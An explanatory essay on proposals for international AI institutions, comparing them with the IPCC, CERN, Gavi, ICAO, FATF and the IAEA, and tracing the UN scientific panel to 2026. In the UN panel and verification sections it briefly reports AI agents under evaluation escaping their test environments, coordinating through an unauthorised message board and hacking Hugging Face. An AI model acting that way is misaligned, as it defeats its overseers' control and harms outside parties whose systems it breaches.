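# Surveying past international institutions before proposing new ones for AI

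## What did Maas and Villalobos survey, and how?

No international organisation has general authority over artificial intelligence. People who want to create one tend to compare it to an older organisation for another problem, such as nuclear power, climate change or aviation safety. In *International AI Institutions* (2023), Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos catalogued these older organisations and the proposed AI bodies that other authors had modelled on them.

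Maas and Villalobos were writing at the end of several months of calls for new international AI institutions. By April 2023 the open-source AI group LAION was calling for a publicly funded supercomputing facility modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had also been pushing a "CERN for AI" that spring, and he later noted in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance* that the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were coming round to many of the same ideas. In May three leaders of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. This authority could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, demand audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. In July the UN Secretary-General António Guterres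 welcomed calls for a new UN body inspired by the IAEA, ICAO or IPCC (*Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023)). In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, asked for an AI counterpart to the IPCC in her *2023 State of the Union Address*.

Five older bodies matter most in this debate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear energy and sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material into weapons. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments and leaves the policy decisions to them. According to the policy institute Chatham House, CERN gives physicists from many countries access to machines that would otherwise be too expensive. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the technical and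 safety standards that states apply to their own airlines and airports. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and publicly names countries that fall short.

It isn't obvious how useful such a comparison is. In the same speech in which he welcomed the idea of a body like the IAEA, Guterres pointed out that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world and leave very little trace. He also said that powerful systems were already in the hands of the public, and that private companies lead in AI to a degree rarely seen in other strategic technologies. Even so, China formally proposed a dedicated international institution for AI in July 2025, and a later post on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog still cited the creation of the IAEA to argue for one. A catalogue can show which institutions people keep using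 as models, what they want from them, and which others they have overlooked, though it can't settle whether the argument holds.

### Origin and standing

Maas is a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI and has a doctorate in law from the University of Copenhagen, according to his institute biography. The institute was called the Legal Priorities Project when it published the survey. Maas announced the survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, on 27 September 2023.

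The survey is the first of four AI Foundations Reports. The second covers metaphors for AI and their influence on policy, the third covers key terms and definitions, and the fourth, Maas's *Advanced AI governance* (2023), covers the wider literature on problems, options and proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites the survey in a note for readers who want a review of proposed institutions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, lists the survey in *Global Governance of AI* among the comparative studies behind its own building blocks for AI governance.

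### Five approaches to governing AI across borders

Maas and Villalobos start by distinguishing five approaches to governing AI internationally, only one of which is to found a new organisation. Much of the disagreement among proponents of these approaches is about how far existing law and organisations can already deal with AI.

A government can skip international negotiation and rely on domestic rules with effects abroad. Export controls on AI chips work this way, because the supply chain has chokepoints that a few countries control. The "Brussels effect" is another example, in which companies outside Europe adopt EU rules because they want to sell there.

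Many international lawyers believe that AI already falls under existing law. Human rights law, the law of war and the doctrine of state responsibility bind states whatever technology they use, so the remaining task is to clarify how these rules apply to AI. Lawyers have done this before with mixed success, for example for submarine warfare and cyberwar.

Other writers concede that the law has gaps and want existing organisations to fill them. One proposal would give the G20, the forum of large economies, a coordinating committee for AI. Another would change the mandate or membership of an AI research centre under UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. States could also attach reservations or explanatory memoranda to treaties they have joined, so that those treaties cover AI more clearly.

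The fourth approach is to create new institutions modeled on past ones, and the "IAEA for AI" is an example. Proponents of the fifth approach also want new institutions, but doubt that any past institution offers much of a model. Their ideas include comprehensive global regimes and "regulatory markets", in which private regulators would compete to oversee AI companies under government supervision.

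Maas and Villalobos concentrate on the fourth approach and touch on the fifth. They give two reasons for this focus. First, a purpose-built institution might respond better to the novelty, stakes and technical features of advanced AI. Second, the political mood of 2023 seemed unusually favourable, with governments, international organisations and leading AI companies all voicing support. The first reason is tentative, and the second could soon stop applying. They don't claim that new institutions are more feasible than the alternatives.

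Maas and Villalobos warn that states now often prefer to extend existing norms or adapt existing organisations, and that proposals based on bodies founded decades ago may underestimate how much has changed since. US policy, for example, has been shifting from treaties towards non-binding agreements, and some trends suggest that international organisations are becoming less central to world politics. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, similarly forecasts a regime complex, meaning a set of partly overlapping institutions with no clear hierarchy, rather than a single institution.

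Existing institutions are likely to influence any new ones that states build, so it helps to know what models are available. *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Maas 2024), a talk that restates the survey's classification, cites work by the political scientists Bernhard Reinsberg and Oliver Westerwinter on how states design organisations. States tend to copy features from existing organisations with similar members and tasks, because copying takes fewer resources than starting afresh and reduces uncertainty for designers who cannot work out every consequence in advance.

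### Sorting institutions by what they do

Maas and Villalobos define an international institution broadly. Their definition includes formal organisations with a founding document, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), and small treaty bodies, such as the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. It also includes informal groupings of states, such as the G7 club of rich democracies, which has no founding treaty. The survey excludes treaties that create no institution.

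Maas and Villalobos first sort these institutions by function, meaning the job each one does. This gives seven groups, which they call "models".

| Model | What its institutions do | Common examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establish what experts agree on, so that governments share one picture of a problem | IPCC |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Help states converge on a response, often through non-binding norms | G7, G20, the UN climate conferences |
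| Coordination of policy and regulation | Align national rules and help states carry them out | ICAO, FATF, WTO |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Prevent the production, spread or irresponsible use of something dangerous | The IAEA's Department of Safeguards |
| Stabilization and emergency response | Warn of emergencies and keep them from upsetting social stability or peace | The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators |
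| International joint research | Pool the efforts of several states in one scientific project | CERN, the International Space Station |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Bring a technology or good to those who lack it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |

In the second step, Maas and Villalobos describe every model under the same five headings. They start with its functions and forms, then list the examples that AI writers commonly cite. Next they list underexplored examples, which those writers have rarely or never used but which look promising. The last two headings cover proposals for AI institutions based on the model, and critiques of the model in general and of its use for AI.

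Besides the Financial Stability Board, common examples of the emergency response model include the UN's disaster risk office and Interpol's "red notice" alerts. Under the next heading, Maas and Villalobos add two examples that AI writers had not picked up, including the World Health Organization's procedure for declaring an international health emergency. They then find only a couple of AI proposals, such as a Geotechnology Stability Board that would coordinate national regulators to keep AI from upsetting relations between states. They find very little criticism of the model in the literature, so they add their own objection that a body that responds once a dangerous system is already in use may be far too slow. Using the same headings for every model makes it easy to see where the literature is thin, as it is here.

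The current version covers 35 common examples, 24 underexplored ones and 49 proposals for AI institutions. The September 2023 announcement reported more than 33 common examples, 22 underexplored ones and 47 proposals. The current text includes a proposal missing from the announcement's overview table, the Global AI Observatory, which would collect incident reports and publish an annual account of the state of AI.

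The proposals are spread very unevenly. The announcement's table has sixteen entries for enforcement and eleven for joint research, but three for scientific consensus-building and two for emergency response. The imbalance is large even though some of the sixteen are modest, like a registry of advanced chips or a code of conduct for states. In 2023, people who wanted a new AI institution mostly wanted it to enforce rules on AI or to develop the technology.

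These totals are probably best read as counts of entries, since the same body can appear more than once. For example, the Advanced AI Governance Organisation that Lewis Ho and colleagues had proposed would both set standards and monitor compliance, and it appears under both coordination and enforcement.

### What the sorting does to the "IAEA for AI"

The IAEA shows best what this way of sorting achieves. It comes up under four of the seven models:

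- As a body that sets rules, it is a common example under coordination of policy and regulation, next to ICAO and FATF.
- Its Department of Safeguards, which carries out the inspections, is the most prominent example under enforcement.
- Its nuclear fuel bank, a reserve that states can draw on if they meet certain conditions, appears under the distribution of benefits.
- One of its conventions, the 1986 agreement on early notification of a nuclear accident, is an underexplored example under emergency response.

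Advocates of "an IAEA for AI" mean at least four different things by it. OpenAI described the enforcement part, with inspections, audits and limits on deployment. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, want an AI safety agency that draws on the IAEA, but they also want a body like the IAEA to make sure that poorer countries share in the benefits of AI. The researchers Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager look to an IAEA network through which countries with mature nuclear programmes pass on knowledge to beginners. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman is partly attracted by the way the agency runs itself, with a board that oversees operations continuously between the annual meetings of all members. The objection that nobody can inspect software the way inspectors check uranium counts against OpenAI's version but hardly affects Stafford and Trager's.

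Sorting by function also separates jobs that one organisation does together. The IAEA both promotes nuclear energy and polices it, and these jobs may depend on each other, since access to the technology gives states a reason to accept inspection. A reader who goes through the models one at a time could miss that connection. Maas and Villalobos ask whether AI might need a "hybrid" institution with a dual mandate like the IAEA's, and leave the answer to later research.

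### How they gathered the material

In the main text, Maas and Villalobos describe what they include and how they arrange it, but not how they found it. They name no databases or search terms, give no cut-off date, and set no rule for how often writers must cite an institution before it counts as a "common" example. They also don't define what makes an underexplored example "promising".

The lack of a search procedure matters little for most uses, because the common examples are familiar and a reader can trace each proposal to the people who made it. But it makes the totals hard to assess, since nobody can repeat the search and check whether 49 proposals is close to everything that existed in 2023 or only what two well-read specialists had come across. The label "underexplored" is even less reliable, because it rests on a claim that other writers had seldom or never used an example, and that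 claim depends on how thorough the search was. The 24 entries under that label are best taken as informed suggestions about where to look next.

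## Which past institutions are models for shared knowledge, research and benefits?

Few of the AI proposals in the 2023 survey were for institutions that establish what experts agree on, but the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel in 2025. Plans for a joint AI laboratory, or for a fund to spread the benefits of AI, generally require more money from states, and some also require secrecy or a monopoly.

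### The IPCC and a scientific panel for AI

The IPCC assesses climate research published in peer-reviewed journals and does none of its own. Its scientists work in groups on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on reducing emissions. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the reports come with a summary for policymakers, which representatives of 195 governments must approve line by line. This gives governments a stake in the findings, which then feed directly into national and international policy. But the process typically takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts to reach a political compromise.

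In 2018, France and Canada were already planning an Intergovernmental Panel on AI, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The plan became the Global Partnership on AI, which had 28 countries and the EU as members by 2024. The partnership carried out research meant to bridge theory and practice, whereas the IPCC assesses existing research and asks governments to approve its conclusions.

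Other authors adapted the original idea. According to Maas and Villalobos, Luke Kemp and colleagues wanted a panel that would measure and forecast progress in AI. It would publish a full assessment every three years and quick reports on special issues in between. Geoff Mulgan and colleagues compared their Global AI Observatory to the IPCC, but also wanted it to keep a registry of crucial AI systems, help with legislation and offer model laws. Drafting model laws would depart from the IPCC's principle of never prescribing policy.

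Ho, Barnhart and colleagues propose a Commission on Frontier AI in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). The commission would establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of the most advanced systems, and on how to manage them. They expect it to struggle with politicization and the limited research on advanced AI.

Huw Roberts argues that AI isn't ready for a body like the IPCC. Almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments came before the IPCC, and scientists agree much less about some AI risks than they do about climate change. The closest AI had come by 2024 was a UK-led report on the safety of advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The British government commissioned it in November 2023, and Bengio's team presented an interim version six months later. One possible reply is that a panel can be useful before there is a consensus, as long as it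 shows clearly where experts disagree.

Joe Bak-Coleman and colleagues worry more about data. Climate researchers have rich data and understand the mechanisms fairly well, while researchers studying digital technologies often can't get the data they need from companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues still want a panel, and hope it would have enough leverage to persuade companies to share key data. Pouget and colleagues are cautious about this, because competition and legal concerns could affect what companies choose to share.

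### What the UN built

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts convened by the Secretary-General, recommended an international scientific panel. It named four precedents: the IPCC, its biodiversity counterpart IPBES, the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation, and the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research. The advisory body admired their systematic approach but thought none was perfectly suited to AI and the UN should not replicate any of them directly. It suggested 30 to 50 experts, an annual report, quarterly digests on how AI could help development, and extra reports when new risks emerged.

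A few weeks earlier, Pouget and colleagues had given the UN nearly the opposite advice. They thought the UN's strength was bringing governments together, so it should follow the IPCC fairly closely and let governments help write reports over several years. A separate body of independent scientists would assess the risks of advanced AI every year. Pouget and colleagues warned that a UN process led only by scientists might dilute the content on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

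The UN General Assembly mostly sided with the scientists in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI that August. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They synthesize existing research in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive", and they may not cover military AI.

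Independence from governments was contentious in the negotiations, according to Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and more say over its membership. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The result differs from both of its closest relatives:

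| | IPCC | IPBES | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per assessment | Five to seven years | About three years | One year, with thematic briefs in between |
| Governments' role in the text | Approve the summary line by line | Help set the scope and approve the summary, usually in less detail | Hear updates, but approve nothing |
| Who decides the working rules | All member states, in plenary | All member states, in plenary | Left open in the resolution |

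The resolution had passed without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointment of the members and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to a UN press release. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 members by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The members include two Americans and two Chinese scientists, and the co-chairs are Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

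Less than five months later, on 1 July, the panel published a preliminary report in time for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its central warning was that safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they make major decisions, but may get it too late to act. In September, the panel announced an additional brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief was about AI agents that had breached the systems of the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating the agents.

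Roberts was wrong if the claim was that nobody could set up a body like the UN Scientific Panel on AI without decades of groundwork. It is much less clear whether governments will treat the panel's findings as authoritative. An article in Tech Policy Press, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticizes the panel for presenting a "broad consensus" when its mandate was to document disagreements too. If the article is right, the panel left out the disagreements that would have been its best reply to Roberts.

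The same article gives Bak-Coleman's objection some support. The panel warns that AI developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its claims about what AI can do. The General Assembly gave the panel no power to demand better evidence. Oweke also doubts that the panel can stay free of industry influence, since four members have their main jobs at large US technology firms.

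Funding is another weak point. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources and invited companies, foundations and other donors to contribute as long as their contributions are public. The journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

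The panel's next annual report is due in time for a second Global Dialogue in May 2027. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel when it reviews its wider digital agreement, in the session that starts in September 2027. American opposition hasn't softened much. In September 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

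### CERN and three kinds of joint AI project

European governments founded CERN in the 1950s. Under its convention, member states contribute according to their national income, and each has one vote on the council that sets the programme and budget. The convention also bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

People who call for a "CERN for AI" all want to pool money and talent, but they disagree about whether to keep CERN's openness. Philipp Slusallek, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, wants to keep it. As Maas and Villalobos describe his plan, collaborators would share data and knowledge freely to speed up both the development and the use of AI. LAION made a similar proposal in 2023 for a supercomputing facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips, overseen by democratically elected institutions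 in the participating countries.

Ho and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent for a narrower institution, an AI Safety Project. It would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models to work on technical ways to reduce AI's risks. CERN is strictly intergovernmental, but this project would also admit companies and civil society groups. It would also be much less open than CERN. To stop models and dangerous techniques from leaking, it would divide information between teams, restrict access to models and review work internally. Ho and colleagues worry that companies might not give the project enough access, and that it could draw safety researchers away from the laboratories building the most advanced systems, where they may be more useful.

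Andrea Miotti's Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would run the only advanced AI facility in the world. Everyone else would be under a global moratorium on systems above a set threshold of computing power, and MAGIC would share its breakthroughs only after proving them safe. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent than CERN, which shares little with MAGIC beyond pooled research. Under that plan, the United States proposed an international Atomic Development Authority with a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the terms, and states never created the authority. Daniel Dewey, who had suggested a similar monopoly for hazardous AI development, admitted it might be politically intractable.

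International control is probably even harder to achieve for AI than it was for atomic weapons. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs in 1946, so it was offering to give up a monopoly. Today several companies in at least two rival countries would have to stop their most advanced work, and their governments would have to trust each other to enforce the halt.

Divyansh Kaushik and Matt Korda oppose any large government project to solve AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. They think such a project couldn't massively accelerate safety research. They also reject the comparison with the Manhattan Project, which had one goal, because AI safety researchers disagree about what safety means and how to achieve it.

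Disagreement would probably be a bigger problem for some of the plans than for others. A shared laboratory can work despite disagreement. Teams at CERN run competing experiments on the same accelerator, and an AI Safety Project could do much the same with shared computing power. MAGIC has a bigger problem, since it would have to settle what counts as proof of safety before it could release anything.

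The economic case for copying CERN is also weaker than it looks. Research accelerators on the scale of CERN's have little commercial use, so governments have to pay for them, whereas private companies already build AI supercomputers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%. A joint project without either of them would start with the remaining 10%. It could still be worthwhile for universities and smaller companies that have no other access to such computers, but that is a more modest aim than matching the leading companies.

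European plans have moved in roughly this direction. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and compared the scheme to a CERN for AI. LAION had asked for the same number of chips. But the Commission planned several sites with private companies as partners, which is closer to Charlotte Stix's earlier idea of a European headquarters with a network of affiliated laboratories than to a single CERN.

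### Gavi, the fuel bank and access to AI

Gavi pools money from governments and private donors to buy vaccines for lower-income countries. Countries qualify by income, and most pay a share of the cost that rises as they get richer. Maas and Villalobos classify this as unrestricted sharing, because Gavi doesn't have to worry about what a country might do with a vaccine.

The IAEA's fuel bank holds a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which a country can buy if its normal supply of reactor fuel fails for political reasons. To qualify, the country must have an agreement in force that lets IAEA inspectors check its nuclear material. The reserve gives countries one less reason to build their own enrichment plants, which could also produce material for bombs.

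Ho and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Collaborative that borrows from both. This public-private partnership would use money from member states and development programmes to buy or develop advanced AI systems, and would make them available to societies that would otherwise go without. Access could also be a reward for countries that join an international agreement on AI safety.

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager explain why the leading country might agree to share. If its rivals have little hope of catching up, they are likely to lose a race, but racing may still push everyone to take more risks. The leader can offer them some of its technology in return for staying out of the race. The rivals get technology they couldn't have built in time, and the leader keeps its lead. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard effect", and suggest that the leader could share the wealth from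 advanced AI instead if sharing the technology is unattractive. They compare the bargain to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states gave up nuclear weapons and kept access to civilian nuclear technology.

The bargain depends heavily on how far ahead the leader is. A country that still thinks it can win has less reason to accept, and the leader has more reason to fear that shared technology will help that country catch up. American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models, according to the UN panel. So the argument probably applies better to deals between one of these two countries and the rest of the world than to a deal between them.

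Sharing advanced AI could also spread dangerous capabilities, a risk that Ho and colleagues raise about their own proposal. The fuel bank is only a partly helpful model because uranium is a physical material that inspectors can measure and a reactor uses up. Anyone with a copy of an AI model can copy it again, so a scheme that sets conditions on access would probably have to keep the model on its own servers and let countries use it remotely. That would make access easier to withdraw but leave poorer countries dependent on whoever runs the servers.

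Even a safe system may do little good in a country without reliable internet, computing power or trained people. Michael Veale and colleagues have criticized AI initiatives for including people from poorer countries without giving them the resources to take part meaningfully. Maas and Villalobos expect benefit-sharing institutions to face the same criticism.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI focused on these basic obstacles and found that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. Its proposed global fund would pay for shared computing, data sets, testing tools and other support, but would not guarantee access to the most advanced systems. The fund is closer to Gavi than to the fuel bank, and it largely avoids the problem of spreading dangerous technology.

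The advisory body estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies. That was less than 1% of estimated private investment in AI in 2023, but large by the standards of UN fundraising. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, which supports all kinds of development goals, raised $57.7 million in 2023, about a sixth of the lower figure. Companies had given it only $83,155 since 2017, so a plan that relies on company contributions looks optimistic.

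When the General Assembly set up the scientific panel in 2025, it asked UN agencies to work within their existing mandates and resources to help countries build AI capacity. The resolution did not create the fund.

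## Which past institutions are models for agreeing, setting and enforcing rules?

Governments can share research or pay into a fund without changing how they regulate their own AI companies. They give up more under the survey's other four models, where states agree on norms, turn them into detailed standards, accept compliance checks, or act together in an emergency.

### Political agreement

The G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich democracies, are common examples of forums where states agree on a shared response. Members of a small club already agree on a lot, so they can move quickly. The G7 started talks on AI in May 2023 and had a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI by October, according to Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024). The OECD then began working out how to monitor the organisations that adopt it. But the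 code is soft law, which influences behaviour without binding anyone, and China did not help write it.

UN climate conferences include almost every country. Maas and Villalobos report the common complaint that such forums are slow and agree only to what the least willing member will accept. Other writers reply that AI rules made without China could be ineffective.

In 1998, Canada and Norway signed a declaration that grew into a network of 11 committed states and several campaign groups. Maas and Villalobos credit this network with an outsized influence on projects such as the International Criminal Court. However, the United States, China and Russia never joined the court, and a similar coalition for AI could leave out nearly all the leading developers.

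The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, one of two newer initiatives open to every country, is a place for discussion and can't make binding rules. The General Assembly created it in the same resolution as the scientific panel, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI, a pledge on child safety and other initiatives at the meeting, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026).

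The other initiative is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China's premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compare its proposed design with 14 other institutions and agreements in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. Any sovereign state could join the organisation, whereas the G7 process is for states with shared values. The organisation's agenda also gives more weight to development and access to AI than to rights and safety.

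Guey and colleagues scored each case out of five, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. China's organisation scored one. In June 2026 it was still only a proposal, and nobody had settled who would pay for it or how it would make decisions. China can easily promise open membership at this stage because the members haven't yet had to agree on any rules.

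### How ICAO and FATF get states to comply

Panels of technical experts draft ICAO's standards. The Air Navigation Commission reviews each draft, sends it to member states for comment and revises it. The Council, which has a few dozen member states, then adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard takes effect unless a majority of all ICAO members object, and a state that doesn't apply it must tell ICAO how its own rules differ. The process takes about two years.

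ICAO's auditors check whether each state can supervise its own airlines, but don't inspect the airlines themselves. Supervision takes aviation laws, a working regulator, trained inspectors, a licensing system and a way to fix the problems inspectors find. ICAO publishes the results but can't ground an aircraft. Its members can, because they only have to recognise another state's certificates if these meet ICAO's minimum standards. The United States and the European Union both restrict airlines from countries with weak oversight.

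FATF works in a similar way, although it has no founding treaty. It publishes 40 recommendations, and assessors from other countries evaluate how well a country follows them. The assessors read the country's laws, visit for about two weeks, and interview officials and banks. They rate both the laws and how well the laws work in practice. FATF's members discuss the assessors' report at a plenary meeting and adopt it.

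A country with poor results normally gets a year to improve. If it doesn't do enough, FATF agrees an action plan with its government and puts the country on a public "grey list" for increased monitoring. The worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, go on a "black list", and FATF asks its members to apply extra checks or countermeasures to them. Banks around the world treat listed countries as riskier, which makes it harder and more expensive to do business there. This gives countries outside FATF a strong reason to follow rules they had little say in writing.

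Microsoft points out that formal treaty commitments were easier to get when states founded ICAO towards the end of the Second World War. FATF is probably the more useful example for AI in this respect, because it shows that a group of economically powerful states can start an institution without a treaty.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues combined these ideas in a 2023 proposal for an International AI Organization. As Maas and Villalobos describe it, the organisation would set standards for the oversight of civilian AI and certify the countries that meet them. Each country would regulate its own AI companies, and the organisation would check each country's regulator. It could also provide monitoring for governments that can't yet do their own.

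Trade restrictions would put pressure on countries to join. Certified countries would refuse goods from uncertified countries, and any other goods whose supply chain used AI from one. They could also stop exporting advanced chips to uncertified countries.

| | ICAO | FATF | Trager and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | A state's oversight of aviation | A state's laws against money laundering and how well they work | A state's oversight of civilian AI |
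| What a state can lose | Access for its airlines to other countries | Easy access to foreign banks | Export markets, and possibly chips |
| Who imposes the cost | Other states | Banks and other states | Other certified states |

Trager and colleagues prefer this to international inspection of companies partly because of trade secrets. An international inspector who examines an advanced AI system could learn information useful to rival companies or governments. A national regulator would keep that information within the country. They also think their organisation could set, monitor and enforce standards with more agility than the alternatives.

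The drawback is that this model depends entirely on the national regulator, and even a well-regarded one can fail. In aviation, for example, the US regulator had delegated part of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. Governments that see their AI companies as national champions may be even more tempted to regulate them leniently.

The trade restrictions could also be difficult to apply. A customs officer can't tell whether somebody used an uncertified AI system to design a machine or write its software. Chips are easier to control, because only a few countries make the most advanced ones and the equipment to produce them. But if the United States or China did not join, the other countries would have to restrict trade with one of the world's two largest economies, and many would probably refuse.

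Ho and colleagues' Advanced AI Governance Organization could check compliance with its standards in several ways, from self-reporting to detecting and inspecting large data centres. Ho and colleagues aren't sure how to persuade states to take part, and they doubt that the organization could update its standards fast enough. ICAO takes two years per standard, which would be a long time in AI. To avoid such delays, states could agree on general duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before release, and let technical experts update the tests.

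Research by von Ingersleben, cited in the survey, offers some support for this division of labour. Technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on AI standards, but their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical standards. A standards body might therefore make more progress on methods of measurement than on deciding which systems to allow.

### How the IAEA checks states

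Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without nuclear weapons must agree to safeguards that let the IAEA monitor all its nuclear material. The country first declares what it has and where, then records any changes. Inspectors compare these records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. As Afina and Lewis explain in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), bomb-making materials such as plutonium and highly enriched uranium have unique signatures, so even tiny traces can expose secret work.

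Afina and Lewis consider the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. The agency found violations in North Korea but couldn't reverse them, and it has no power to punish a country. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the agency evaluates evidence and makes recommendations, while the UN Security Council and individual states decide what to do.

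Iran is Wasil's main example. After the agency found that Iran had broken the treaty, sanctions led to negotiations and then to a deal that allowed extensive inspections. The deal took effect in 2016, but the United States withdrew two years later and reimposed sanctions, which greatly weakened it.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has the same weakness, although it can launch some inspections at 12 hours' notice. It suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021 for breaking the chemical weapons ban. Russia, which supports Syria and has a veto in the Security Council, blocked tougher measures.

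An AI agency would face this problem in its most important cases, since the United States and China both have a veto. Neither has to accept full IAEA safeguards, because the treaty recognises them as nuclear-armed states. The IAEA's experience with countries such as Iran is therefore a poor guide to inspecting the two leading AI powers. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a better precedent, because the two rivals agreed to check each other's compliance.

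The IAEA also took decades to acquire its present powers:

- **1957:** states founded the agency, a few years after US President Eisenhower had proposed it.
- **1961:** it adopted its first safeguards document.
- **1968:** the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it a leading role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.
- **1997:** the Additional Protocol gave inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it, after Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them.

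Maas and Villalobos suggest that such slow growth may not be adequate for AI. But the delays were due more to what states would accept than to the time it takes to build an agency. A small AI agency that already had trained staff and some legal authority could expand much faster after a serious accident than one that states had to create from nothing.

### Two proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

OpenAI's leaders and the legal scholar Simon Chesterman both proposed agencies modeled on the IAEA, but with different jobs. OpenAI's agency would do most of its inspecting and testing before a system could do damage.

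Chesterman's International Artificial Intelligence Agency would have narrower prohibitions and graduated enforcement. He wants to ban lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, and AI systems that pose a real risk of becoming uncontrollable or uncontainable. The agency would write safety standards, but much of its work would concern incidents. It would share information about "rogue" systems, give early notice of emergencies and develop forensic methods to identify who was responsible.

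States might accept Chesterman's agency more easily, since it wouldn't need routine access to every leading company. But it would help less against a system that causes irreversible harm the first time it escapes control. OpenAI's version would suit that danger better, but only if inspectors can recognise an unsafe system when they test it.

### Can inspectors verify an AI agreement?

Afina and Lewis think IAEA-style verification wouldn't work for AI. Nuclear weapons require special materials, whereas AI is mostly software, has many ordinary uses and spreads easily, especially when developers release it openly. They prefer a model based on the US Food and Drug Administration, in which developers release products in stages after audits and risk assessments. They also wrote in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI.

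That last point is now harder to defend. The Center on International Cooperation recounts that OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board before hacking Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident showed that loss of control is more than a hypothetical concern, though it wasn't a catastrophe.

Stewart agrees that inspectors can't safeguard AI systems the way they safeguard uranium. He thinks there is more to learn from the IAEA's advisory missions, in which outside experts assess how well prepared a country's regulators are. This is close to what ICAO's auditors do, so Stewart's objection to the IAEA model also supports something like Trager and colleagues' proposal.

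Mauricio Baker, who has studied how states verify nuclear arms control, is more optimistic. He focuses on AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors can count chips, and large data centres are difficult to hide. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, verification would be no harder than some problems states managed in nuclear arms control. The preparation would include secure ways to check how chips have been used without revealing a company's secrets.

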